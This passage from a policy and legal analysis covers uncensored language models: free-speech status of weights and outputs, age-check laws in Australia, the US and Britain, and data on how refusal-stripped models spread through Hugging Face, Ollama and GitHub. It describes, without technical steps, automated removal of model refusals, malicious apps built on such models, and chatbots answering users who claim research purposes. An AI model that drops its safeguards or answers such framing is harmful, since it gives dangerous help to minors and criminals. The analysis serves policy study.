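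A set of weights looks more like the chart. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people don't use weights to communicate with each other. An engineer can read a short program, but learns nothing from a list of billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. The argument is convincing for most uploads of uncensored models. A researcher who publishes altered weights alongside a paper, to show colleagues that a safeguard fails, has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection, because the Third Circuit's test depends on the particular use.

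Rozenshtein allows for another exception. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a government can't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. He thinks this seldom matters because most users rely on hosted models and don't need the weights. That argument is much weaker for uncensored models, because the popular hosted services refuse the questions at issue. A court might therefore have to decide whether the models' answers are speech.

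The Supreme Court could change how the First Amendment applies to code. Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned it to decide whether the amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expression. Even if the company won, someone defending an uncensored model would still have to show that its weights communicate something.

### Are a model's answers speech?

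In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI to proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The parties later settled, and by July 2026 courts had given no definitive guidance, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reports. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence.

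Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons for protecting AI answers. One is the public's right to receive information from any source. The other is editorial control, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. On this view, a developer who chooses training data and designs guardrails makes expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does.

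The editorial argument is harder to make for an uncensored model, because its publisher has chosen to allow nearly everything. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, notes that the Moody ruling left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and argues that chatbots resemble those feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that in August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on personalised feeds for minors, calling such a feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests. A model that does whatever its user asks fits that description even better than an ordinary chatbot does.

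The better free-speech argument is based on users' right to receive information, because that right doesn't depend on anyone's editorial choices. Without that right, a government might be able to dictate a chatbot's politics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of an order that chatbots recognise only two genders.

A Minnesota case may produce a clearer answer. A state law that took effect in August 2026 forbids software developers and others to let users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. Elon Musk's company xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. The trial judge refused, mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. An appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October,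 MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. Neither decision settles whether a state may ban an AI tool because of what it lets people make.

### What Brandenburg protects

The government can punish a few kinds of speech. One is advocacy of crime, but only when it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. The Supreme Court set this test in Brandenburg v. Ohio, when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally.

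An uncensored model's publisher would rarely meet the Brandenburg test. The publisher may have uploaded the model months before a stranger typed in a plan, and had no particular intention about that stranger. Nor could a court easily recognise an intention in the model that told a congressional staff member "Yes, you should". Instructions have less protection, because a court can treat them as help with a crime, as in Rice v. Paladin. Brandenburg therefore gives the most protection to encouragement, which is probably the greater worry when a lonely teenager has a small model on a laptop.

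### How strict a test a ban would face

Suppose Congress banned the distribution of uncensored models. The outcome would depend heavily on how a court classified the ban.

| What the court finds | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The ban does not restrict speech | A legitimate aim and a rational connection to it (rational-basis review) | The ban survives |
| The ban restricts some speech, but its aim has nothing to do with what anyone says | An important aim, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) | Uncertain, and dependent on evidence of harm |
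| The ban depends on the subjects a model will discuss | A compelling aim and the least restrictive effective means (strict scrutiny) | The ban probably fails, unless it is very narrow |
| Officials must approve speech before publication | Enough to overcome a heavy presumption against such a "prior restraint" | The approval rule probably fails |

The government's best precedent is Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on posting it because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. Government lawyers could argue that a ban on uncensored models likewise targets what a file does.

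The comparison with the DVD program is seriously flawed because that program unlocked a disc, while a language model produces text, and the ban would aim to stop people from getting certain text. An uncensored model is also hard to define without naming the subjects it should refuse, which would make the ban depend on content. Thayer expects intermediate scrutiny for rules that apply to all chatbots alike, but a ban on uncensored ones would not be such a rule. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues for the stricter test.

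The evidence of harm would then matter a great deal. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not prove that the games caused harm. The evidence that uncensored models encourage violence similarly falls short of proof. A narrower ban on models that can build working exploits would be more likely to survive, since the evidence of harm is stronger and the Third Circuit wrote that laws against distributing destructive computer viruses are not automatically unconstitutional.

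Requiring approval before release might be harder to defend than punishing harmful releases afterwards. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, but they would still class limits on open release as a prior restraint. Both views can be right if the limits also keep people from getting a model's answers.

### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and 45 other countries, protects the freedom to receive and impart information. The European Court of Human Rights does not use fixed levels of scrutiny. A restriction must have a clear basis in law and pursue a listed aim, such as public safety or the prevention of crime. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim.

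Whether weights are speech would matter less under this test. In Autronic v. Switzerland (1990), a dispute about a satellite dish, the court held that Article 10 applies to the means of receiving information as well as to the content.

European governments also have more room than America's to restrict encouragement of crime. In Leroy v. France (2008), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a modest fine for a cartoonist who had celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001, without requiring proof that his drawing would provoke an imminent crime. In America, Brandenburg v. Ohio would almost certainly have protected him.

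A restriction can become disproportionate once it stops achieving much. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British injunctions against newspaper reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, were not justified after the book went on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. A government that banned a model already on thousands of laptops would face the same objection. It could reply that it wants to reduce casual access, which doesn't require secrecy, but that aim would justify a duty on hosting sites far more easily than a prison sentence for someone who keeps a copy.

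## Can minors be kept away from uncensored models?

Governments have more freedom to restrict what children can access than what adults can, and Australia has gone furthest in using that freedom to regulate AI. Since March 2026, it has required companies to check the ages of Australian users if their chatbots are likely to give children instructions for killing people. American and British measures have mostly concerned sexual content and AI companions. No age rule in force in any of the three countries clearly applies to a model that a teenager runs on their own laptop.

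Eight in ten UK children already use ordinary AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom, the British communications regulator (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026).

### Magazines, video games and pornography sites

In 1965 Sam Ginsberg, a Long Island shopkeeper, sold a 16-year-old boy two magazines with pictures of nude women. Adults had a right to buy them, but New York convicted Ginsberg under a law against selling sexual material "harmful to minors" to anyone under 17, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in Ginsberg v. New York (1968). The Court asked only whether legislators could rationally believe that such material harmed children, an easy test for a government to pass. It also stressed that the law supported parents, who could still buy the magazines for their children.

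California later tried to treat violence in the same way, by banning the sale or rental of certain violent video games to under-18s. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court held that minors have free-speech rights of their own and that America has no tradition of shielding them from depictions of violence, which appear even in fairy tales such as Hansel and Gretel. The Court therefore applied strict scrutiny and struck down the law, because the evidence of harm was weak and California had restricted games but not equally violent books and cartoons.

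In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from minors includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. He applied only intermediate scrutiny because, in his view, adults' right to see the material does not include a right to avoid showing their age. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened what adults may lawfully read and watch.

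### Whether Paxton extends to instructions for violence

Paxton probably doesn't extend to instructions for violence. Thomas's reasoning concerns material that minors have no right to receive, and in Brown the Court refused to include violence in that category. Instructions lose their protection when a publisher intends to assist a crime, as in Rice v. Paladin, but the host of a general-purpose chatbot rarely intends that. A state that required age checks for bomb instructions would therefore most likely face strict scrutiny.

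The state would still have a better case than California had for restricting video games. Nobody could show that a game had made a child violent, whereas the two Massachusetts boys who burned themselves making napalm had followed instructions from the internet. An age check also leaves adults free to read what they like. The state's case would be weakest against the objection in *Brown* that California had restricted video games but not cartoons, since a law that put chatbots behind an age check but left *The Anarchist Cookbook* on open websites would look just as selective.

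Legislators could restrict minors' access more easily by regulating sexual content. Many uncensored models will write pornography, so a state could require age checks for that reason, which would also keep children away from the bomb instructions. The Texas threshold of one third doesn't suit a chatbot, though, because a chatbot generates replies on request and has no fixed stock of content to measure. A workable law would have to depend on what the service can produce.

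### Australia's rule for high-risk AI services

Under Australia's code, a service's obligations depend on its capabilities. Trade associations drafted a set of online safety codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, registered them in September 2025. The code for websites and many other online services took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety industry standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. The codes apply to companies of any size, according to *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

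The shared definitions are in eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025). Class 1C material describes or depicts particular sexual fetishes. Class 2 material is broadly what Australia's classification system would restrict to adults. For AI services, the code lists five restricted categories:

- online pornography
- high-impact descriptions of sexual activity
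- self-harm material, including encouragement of suicide or eating disorders
- high-impact violence material, meaning shocking images that are real or look real
- violence instruction material, which encourages, promotes or gives instructions for violence intended to kill or seriously injure another person

The last category covers encouragement as well as instructions, so it would include a chatbot that cheered on a teenager's plan to stab a classmate, even if the chatbot gave no useful advice. It doesn't cover hacking. A recipe for explosives would probably qualify only if the answer related to hurting people. Separate Australian codes and standards deal with terrorist material and other serious content, for adults as well as children.

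eSafety's *Schedule 6- Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) defines a "high impact" generative AI service as one that uses machine learning to let people produce material and is capable of producing any of the five categories. A service falls outside the definition if its controls make the risk "immaterial".

Under that wording, regulators don't have to define an uncensored model, know whether anyone abliterated the weights, or choose a percentage of requests that a model must refuse. A hosted uncensored chatbot fits the definition almost automatically, but many ordinary chatbots might too. In Hadley's tests, models often answered users who claimed to be doing research, and it would be hard to call that risk immaterial.

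A provider inside the definition assesses, for each category, how likely Australian children are to generate the material with its service.

| Risk | Tier | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Measure 10.1: check age and block children, either from the whole service or from generating the material |
| Moderate | 2 | Measure 10.2: do the same, or prevent the material from appearing, test the models regularly and fix what the tests find |
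| Low | 3 | Neither measure |

A service built mainly to generate one of the categories is automatically in Tier 1 for that category. Other providers grade themselves, but they must use a written method and consider who uses the service, including how many users are children. A company might put itself in Tier 1 for pornography and Tier 3 for instructions for violence. The operator of an uncensored chatbot in Tier 2 has a simple choice, because preventing the material would mean censoring the model.

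Measure 10.1 applies only where checks are "technically feasible and reasonably practicable". Acceptable methods include matching a photo ID, estimating age from a face, checking a credit card and asking a parent to confirm the user's age. A tick-box that says "I am over 18" or a rule in the terms of service is not enough on its own. The fact that some children get past a check doesn't by itself prove that the provider broke the code.

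The code regulates online services, so it does not cover a model running at home. A note in eSafety's schedule also clarifies that a site's service does not include text generated with a model downloaded from the site, if the text is not stored there.

### The GUARD Act before and after its narrowing

The GUARD Act, the Senate bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors, originally required age checks for nearly all chatbots. It also proposed fines of up to $100,000. As introduced, the bill's definition of a chatbot included software applications as well as online services, so it arguably covered a downloadable app that came with an uncensored model, though probably not a file of model weights on its own.

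The sponsors narrowed the bill after criticism. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the amended version focuses on AI companions, meaning systems that respond to a user's "emotional disclosures" or present a lasting persona or character. Providers would have to verify age with something tied to a real identity, such as financial records or an age-verified app-store account. The maximum fine rose to $250,000 per violation.

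The narrower bill would disrupt fewer lives, but it would also miss more uncensored models. A hosted chatbot that answers questions about poisons in a flat, encyclopaedic tone would hardly count as a companion, though one with the "bubbly persona" that Samuel Hunter of NCITE described might. Limiting the bill to companions addresses the danger to lonely teenagers fairly well, because a model with a personality is probably better at encouraging them, but it does nothing about teenagers who only want instructions.

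Narrowing the bill also weakens the prediction that it would drive teenagers to unmoderated models. A teenager who can still use ordinary chatbots for homework has less reason to look for a substitute, though one who has lost an AI companion may look harder.

The Judiciary Committee's 22–0 vote did not make the GUARD Act law. The bill could run into trouble in court because it would keep minors off companion chatbots even if their parents approved, whereas the law upheld in Ginsberg let parents buy the magazines for their children.

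### California's three measures

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Users injured by a violation can sue. SB 243 does not require an age check, so operators that don't ask for users' ages may not know which users are minors.

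Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026) reports that SB 300 would strengthen the sexual-content rule by banning companion platforms from producing sexually explicit material for children. The state Senate passed it 38–0 on 26 January and sent it to the Assembly. Neither measure covers instructions for violence against others.

AB 1043, which Governor Gavin Newsom also signed in October 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating systems to ask for the main user's age when someone sets up a phone or computer, and then to tell apps which of four groups the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. App developers must request this information. The law doesn't require anyone to prove the age entered, and it doesn't specify what apps must refuse.

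Under SB 243 and AB 1043 together, though, the operator of a companion app can no longer claim not to know that a user is a minor if the app receives a signal for the 13-to-15 group. The signal would also reach some programs that run models at home, because AB 1043 applies to computers as well as phones. A file of weights is not an app and can't request the signal, so any age restriction would depend on the program that opens the file.

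### Britain's chatbot plans and section 216A

In June 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the government's plans in *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and other chatbots could not offer them sexual role-play. In the July instalment, the department promised further regulations within a year. The plans would affect only the sexual features of an uncensored model that discusses anything, unless sexual content was its main business.

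Section 216A of the Online Safety Act lets ministers amend the Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in serious crimes. Ministers proposed it in March 2026 as a clause in a crime bill, and it became law on 29 April, the date of Royal Assent given in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection. The serious crimes include terrorism offences, so new duties could apply to a hosted chatbot that plans attacks. Those duties would protect users of every age, because illegal content is illegal for adults too.

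Ministers haven't used the power yet. On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on how to use it, which will close on 26 January. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says regulations will follow in 2027. The Act currently covers chatbots that search the web or let users share their replies, but not standalone chatbots that do neither. For instance, Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images from Grok, but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

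The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines an "AI service" as an internet service, which excludes a program running offline on a laptop. In *Round 2*, a note written before Parliament passed the bill, Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, observed that section 216A does not make it illegal to possess or pass on AI tools. He also thought the power was wide enough to let ministers create new offences, and the final text does not expressly bar this. Using the power against people who run models at home would go far beyond anything the government has proposed.

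This is how the measures stand in December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Hosted uncensored chatbot | Model run at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's code | In force since March 2026 | Yes, usually with an age check | No |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Replaced by the narrower text | Yes, with an age check | Arguably an app with a built-in model |
| GUARD Act, narrowed | Approved by a Senate committee | Only if it acts as a companion | Doubtful |
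| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Only if it acts as a companion; no age check | Doubtful |
| California SB 300 | Passed by the state Senate in January 2026 | Only if it acts as a companion | Doubtful |
| California AB 1043 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Through an app, but not an ordinary website | The program may receive an age signal, but not the model file |
| UK chatbot plans | Regulations promised by July 2027 | Sexual content and features only | No |
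| UK section 216A | In force, but no regulations yet | Illegal content, once regulations exist | No, as the government now proposes to use it |

### A 15-year-old in three steps

Suppose a 15-year-old wants a chatbot that will answer anything. He first tries a hosted uncensored service in his web browser.

In Australia, the provider would normally have to check a user's age before letting them generate instructions for violence. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, although a small foreign company that takes payment in cryptocurrency may be hard to find or fine. California doesn't require anyone to check, and a website would get no age signal from the user's device even after January. Britain doesn't require a check either if the service is a standalone text chatbot. British law does require age checks from services that publish their own pornography, including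 AI-generated images, but not for pornography that is only text.

According to Hall's note, even with a rule in place, the boy will face an age check only if the service complies, or if Ofcom notices that it hasn't, chooses to investigate and waits for a result.

Suppose the service does turn him away. He downloads an app that runs a model on his phone.

When a minor runs an uncensored model on his own phone, the app store is probably the only company that will encounter him. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the Australian code for app stores requires a store to take "appropriate action" when a developer breaks its agreement by leaving age checks out of a high-impact app. Apple and Google removed the video-chat app OmeTV from their Australian stores after eSafety contacted them. A store's duty to act is less certain when an app works entirely offline, or when it is a general-purpose program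 that opens any model the user gives it. In California, the operating system will send the app the user's age group, but a minor who set up the phone himself may have entered a false age. In Britain, no one is required to check his age.

A minor with a laptop can avoid app stores and download the model and the program that runs it from ordinary websites. After that, he can use the model without an age check.

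A 15-year-old boy who can't get an uncensored model himself could get a copy from a classmate on a memory stick. No company would be involved, and none of the age rules would apply to the classmate. A legislature could make it a crime for adults to give uncensored models to children, as New York did with the sexual magazines in Ginsberg v. New York, but the supplier is more likely to be another 15-year-old. In Britain, the boy whom age rules are meant to protect could himself be prosecuted for saving bomb-making instructions, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 exempts no children except those below the age of criminal responsibility.

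The value of age checks therefore depends mostly on how many children give up after the first refusal.

### How accurate age checks are

Estimating age from a face is quick and needs no documents, but it is imprecise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024. On a large set of visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014.

With an error of that size, about 22 percent of 15-year-olds would pass as 18 if the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age. If a provider let through only people who look 25 or older, that share would fall to about 0.5 percent, but nine in ten 20-year-olds would fail and need a second check, such as a photo ID. Newer programs seem to be more accurate with teenagers, according to the companies that sell them.

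Document checks are more precise than age estimates, though a teenager can borrow someone else's ID. Some large chatbot companies, including OpenAI, estimate age from how a person uses an account. An uncensored service that promises to keep no records can't use that method, so it would have to check users' ages before giving them access.

These figures also apply only to users who cooperate. Britain's age checks started in July 2025, and within days people found that Discord's face scan would accept a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

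### What users did when the checks began

Pornography provides the best evidence on how people respond to age checks. Ofcom reported that visits to pornography sites from Britain fell by almost a third in the three months after 25 July 2025, when the checks became compulsory. Daily users of virtual private network (VPN) apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose from about 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Part of the fall in visits was probably due to people using VPNs, whose visits would be counted as coming from other countries.

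Users also moved to sites that ignored the rules. In a 2025 paper, David Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in American states with age-verification laws. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51 percent, while searches for its largest non-compliant rival rose by 48 percent and searches for VPNs rose by 24 percent. These figures don't separate children from adults, who may have their own objections to the checks.

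In November 2026 Baroness Keeley, chair of a House of Lords inquiry, cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the new child-safety duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, transcript). Exposure is a closer measure of the effect on children, but much of it happens on social media, so the finding is weak evidence of how well an age check works on a single site.

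Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began on 10 December 2025, and by mid-January eSafety had counted about 4.7 million accounts that platforms had closed or restricted. This count doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and can open another with a false age.

After the chatbot service Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers set up services to attract the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media, according to the law firm CMS. The firm describes these services as generally far less safe.

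I expect age checks on well-known uncensored chatbots to reduce casual use by children, perhaps substantially, and to send more determined children elsewhere. Children blocked from a pornography site usually go to another website, which a regulator can pursue later, but those blocked from a chatbot may run a model on their own computer, beyond the reach of any later check.

### The privacy objections

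Checking children's ages means checking adults' ages too. EFF objects that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank, and that others will avoid chatbots rather than link their identity to their questions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument in *GUARD Act Puts Policymakers, Not Parents, in Charge of Kids’ AI Use* (Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), which points to an October 2025 breach that exposed the IDs of 70,000 Discord users, and to reports that security experts broke into the European Union's age-verification app within two minutes.

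They also predict that courts would almost certainly strike down the GUARD Act. *Brown* supports that prediction, especially for the broad version they discussed. But they don't mention *Paxton*, which strengthened governments' position on sexual content the year before.

Defenders of age checks reply that a good system needs to reveal very little. Smalley's *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (2026) reports that Britain's data protection regulator reviewed 14 age-check providers and concluded in December that verification is possible without threatening privacy. A provider can estimate an age from a selfie and then delete the picture. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) adds that many adults won't need a new check for Britain's social media rules, because a linked credit card or an account more than 16 years old will be enough. Australia's code lets a service rely on a check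 another company has already made, and requires providers to consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate.

Those replies address the claim that age checks must expose people. They are weaker for companies that host uncensored models, because some of these are small and anonymous. Few people would want such a company to hold a scan of their passport next to a list of their questions about drugs or sex. It would be better for an outside company to confirm only that a user is over 18, without learning which service requested the check. A law requiring this would meet much of the privacy objection, though people without documents would still have trouble proving their age and some adults would still refuse to be checked.

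### What parents and devices can do

Parents can act where no company takes part. Apple, Google and Microsoft all offer controls that let a parent approve each new app, block websites and limit how long a child uses a device. On a phone that a parent manages, the parent can stop the second step in the 15-year-old's case by not approving the app, and no one has to judge what counts as an uncensored model.

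Computers are harder to control. A child without administrator rights can't install most software, but some programs run without installation, and files copied from a memory stick bypass website filters. A teenager who manages his own gaming computer has no such limits, and a gaming computer is the household machine most likely to run a good model.

Evidence that home filters work is also modest. In a 2018 study of European and British families, Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing online sexual material. Many families don't use filters. A filter that blocks known download pages for uncensored models is unlikely to do better, since new copies appear under new names.

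AB 1043 could make parental control easier, because a parent would enter the child's age once instead of finding a setting in every app. That helps only if the parent sets up the device and the apps act on the age signal. The law also leaves the decision with the family, which answers part of Huddleston and Londoño's objection to the GUARD Act. A parent who wanted a 17-year-old to use an unrestricted model for a novel could still allow it.

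A local model gives parents one advantage over a hosted one. Many chat programs save conversations on the computer, so a parent who knows where to look can read them without asking a company, though the child can delete them just as easily.

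## Can the sites that distribute uncensored models serve as a checkpoint?

Sites that distribute uncensored models can make them harder for casual users to find, but removing a few models or accounts achieves little, because other people have usually copied the files already. Hugging Face, the best-known model-hosting site, occasionally removes a model but leaves thousands of similar ones up. Australia has written specific duties for such sites, but none requires an age check. Companies that sell uncensored models as a hosted service are easier to regulate, because their customers use a model without receiving the file.

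### How an altered model reaches a user

An uncensored model usually passes through several hands. One person removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the result to Hugging Face. Another makes compressed copies that fit on ordinary computers. Someone else may then use one of the copies to build an app, such as a chatbot or a hacking tool.

To measure this supply chain, the security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through the uploads of 15 prolific accounts. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidate uploads. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets.

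Altering models and repackaging them are mostly the work of different accounts. At least 1,055 accounts had altered a model, and only 24 percent of them had also repackaged any. Of the accounts that had altered a model, 61 percent had published only one uncensored model.

Production jumped after Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released software in late 2025 that automates the removal of refusals. Uploaders published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The software accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. The remainder, roughly 155 a month, is also well above the old rate. The software may have produced some of those too, because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of the method used.

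10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous, although about a sixth of the applications process documents. The 25 percent figure counts every project equally, regardless of use, and most of the projects are obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects, or an average of about seven per project.

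App developers seem to care more about convenience than about how many models exist. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has an online library from which users can download a model with one command. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while 14 percent mention a direct download from Hugging Face. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured and some months before Weidmann's software appeared. The timing is only suggestive, because AI apps of every kind multiplied in those years, but it gives some reason to think that making uncensored models less convenient would reduce their use.

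The study has several weaknesses. Nobody checked GPT-5's verdicts by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models its search had missed. It could easily have missed models whose names and descriptions don't mention their lack of refusals. The search left out other hosting sites, including the Chinese site ModelScope. It also counted uploads, so the same weights may have been counted several times.

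*Consiglieres in the Shadow* covers criminal use in more detail. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI products and found 52 web services that ran on uncensored models and offered sexual role-play, uncensored chat, hacking help and malicious code. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. That is a small number of listings, and erotic role-play was one of the main uses even there. But the lessons matter for any checkpoint, because a newcomer who can't find a ready-made model may still learn how to build a substitute.

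### Why the counts differ

Published counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from a few thousand to more than 12,000, mainly because they use different definitions. Journalists and security firms tend to count models by their labels. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. ThreatDown, a security vendor, found more than 6,000 models whose publishers had labelled them this way. Puresource News cites a count of over 6,000 abliterated models from NCITE, the counter-terrorism centre that held the demonstrations in Congress.

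| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | 10a Labs | Original altered models only |
| Over 6,000 | ThreatDown | Models with a label such as "uncensored" |
| Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker | Models with such a tag in July 2026 |
| 8,608 | Sokhansanj | Uploads that matched safety-related keywords |
| 11,598 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Altered models, copies, blends and some base models |
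| 12,360 | 10a Labs | Originals, compressed copies, blends and datasets |

Tag counts miss any copy whose uploader didn't tag it. That may be why the two tag counts from 2026 are about half of 10a Labs' total from March.

Lin and colleagues identified uncensored models by their ancestry and training data rather than by their labels. They mapped these links across 17,104 language models. Starting from 1,218 models known to be uncensored and some labelled datasets, they used software to infer which others probably were too. They then tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

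Their definition also covers base models, which never had safeguards. The French company Mistral itself published the most popular model on their list, which has more than 19 million downloads.

Download figures are a poor guide to the number of users. ThreatDown reports that the roughly 6,000 models it covered were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days, but one person may download several versions of a model, and automated programs can download the same file repeatedly.

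### What removing the largest accounts would do

10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply chain because three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies (4,205 of 8,164). Repackaging therefore seems like a good place for a checkpoint. This table shows how many copies would remain on Hugging Face if the site removed the largest accounts and nobody replaced them.

| Accounts removed | Copies left | Copies left per original model |
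|---|---|---|
| None | 8,164 | 2.4 |
| Triangle104, the second largest | 7,228 | 2.1 |
| The three largest | 3,959 | 1.1 |
| The five largest | 3,614 | 1.0 |

Even without the three largest accounts, there would be more compressed copies than original models. The copies are unevenly spread, so some originals would have none. Other people have made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, for example, an average of more than nine each. A casual user needs only one working model, and the popular ones would almost certainly remain available.

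The supply would also recover. Uploaders outside the three largest accounts made about 1.1 copies for each original. If they kept to that rate and people kept publishing 338 originals a month, these uploaders would add about 385 copies a month and make up the lost number in 11 months. The largest account runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public, and someone else could replace it sooner by setting up a similar one.

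Removing accounts also deprives other users of ordinary models. The third-largest repackager has uploaded more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as uncensored copies. Closing the account would remove about 70 ordinary models for each uncensored one.

Removing particular models from Ollama's library might do more. Eric Hartford's Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found, largely because Ollama offers it by default. If Ollama dropped Dolphin, the instructions for hundreds of applications would stop working for new users. A programmer could fix that by typing another model's name, but someone who was just following the instructions might give up.

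### What happened after earlier removals

The removal of one user's account from Hugging Face has already provided a rough test of whether these sites can serve as a checkpoint. The user, Triangle104, picked models to copy by looking for words associated with uncensoring and had published 936 compressed copies. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account and all its models disappeared from the site. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the user removed them.

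10a Labs says the models persist as copies elsewhere, which is very likely because the account copied other people's work and the originals were on different accounts. A large account can therefore vanish without cutting off the supply. But the company doesn't say how many of the 936 models have an equivalent elsewhere, and nobody seems to have compared downloads before and after the account vanished, so it is unclear whether fewer people obtained a model.

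Image models are a clearer case of displacement. Civitai, another model-hosting site, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A language model would be just as easy to move. Lin and colleagues found that about 3,800 of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face, a third of the total, were also on at least one of five other leading sites.

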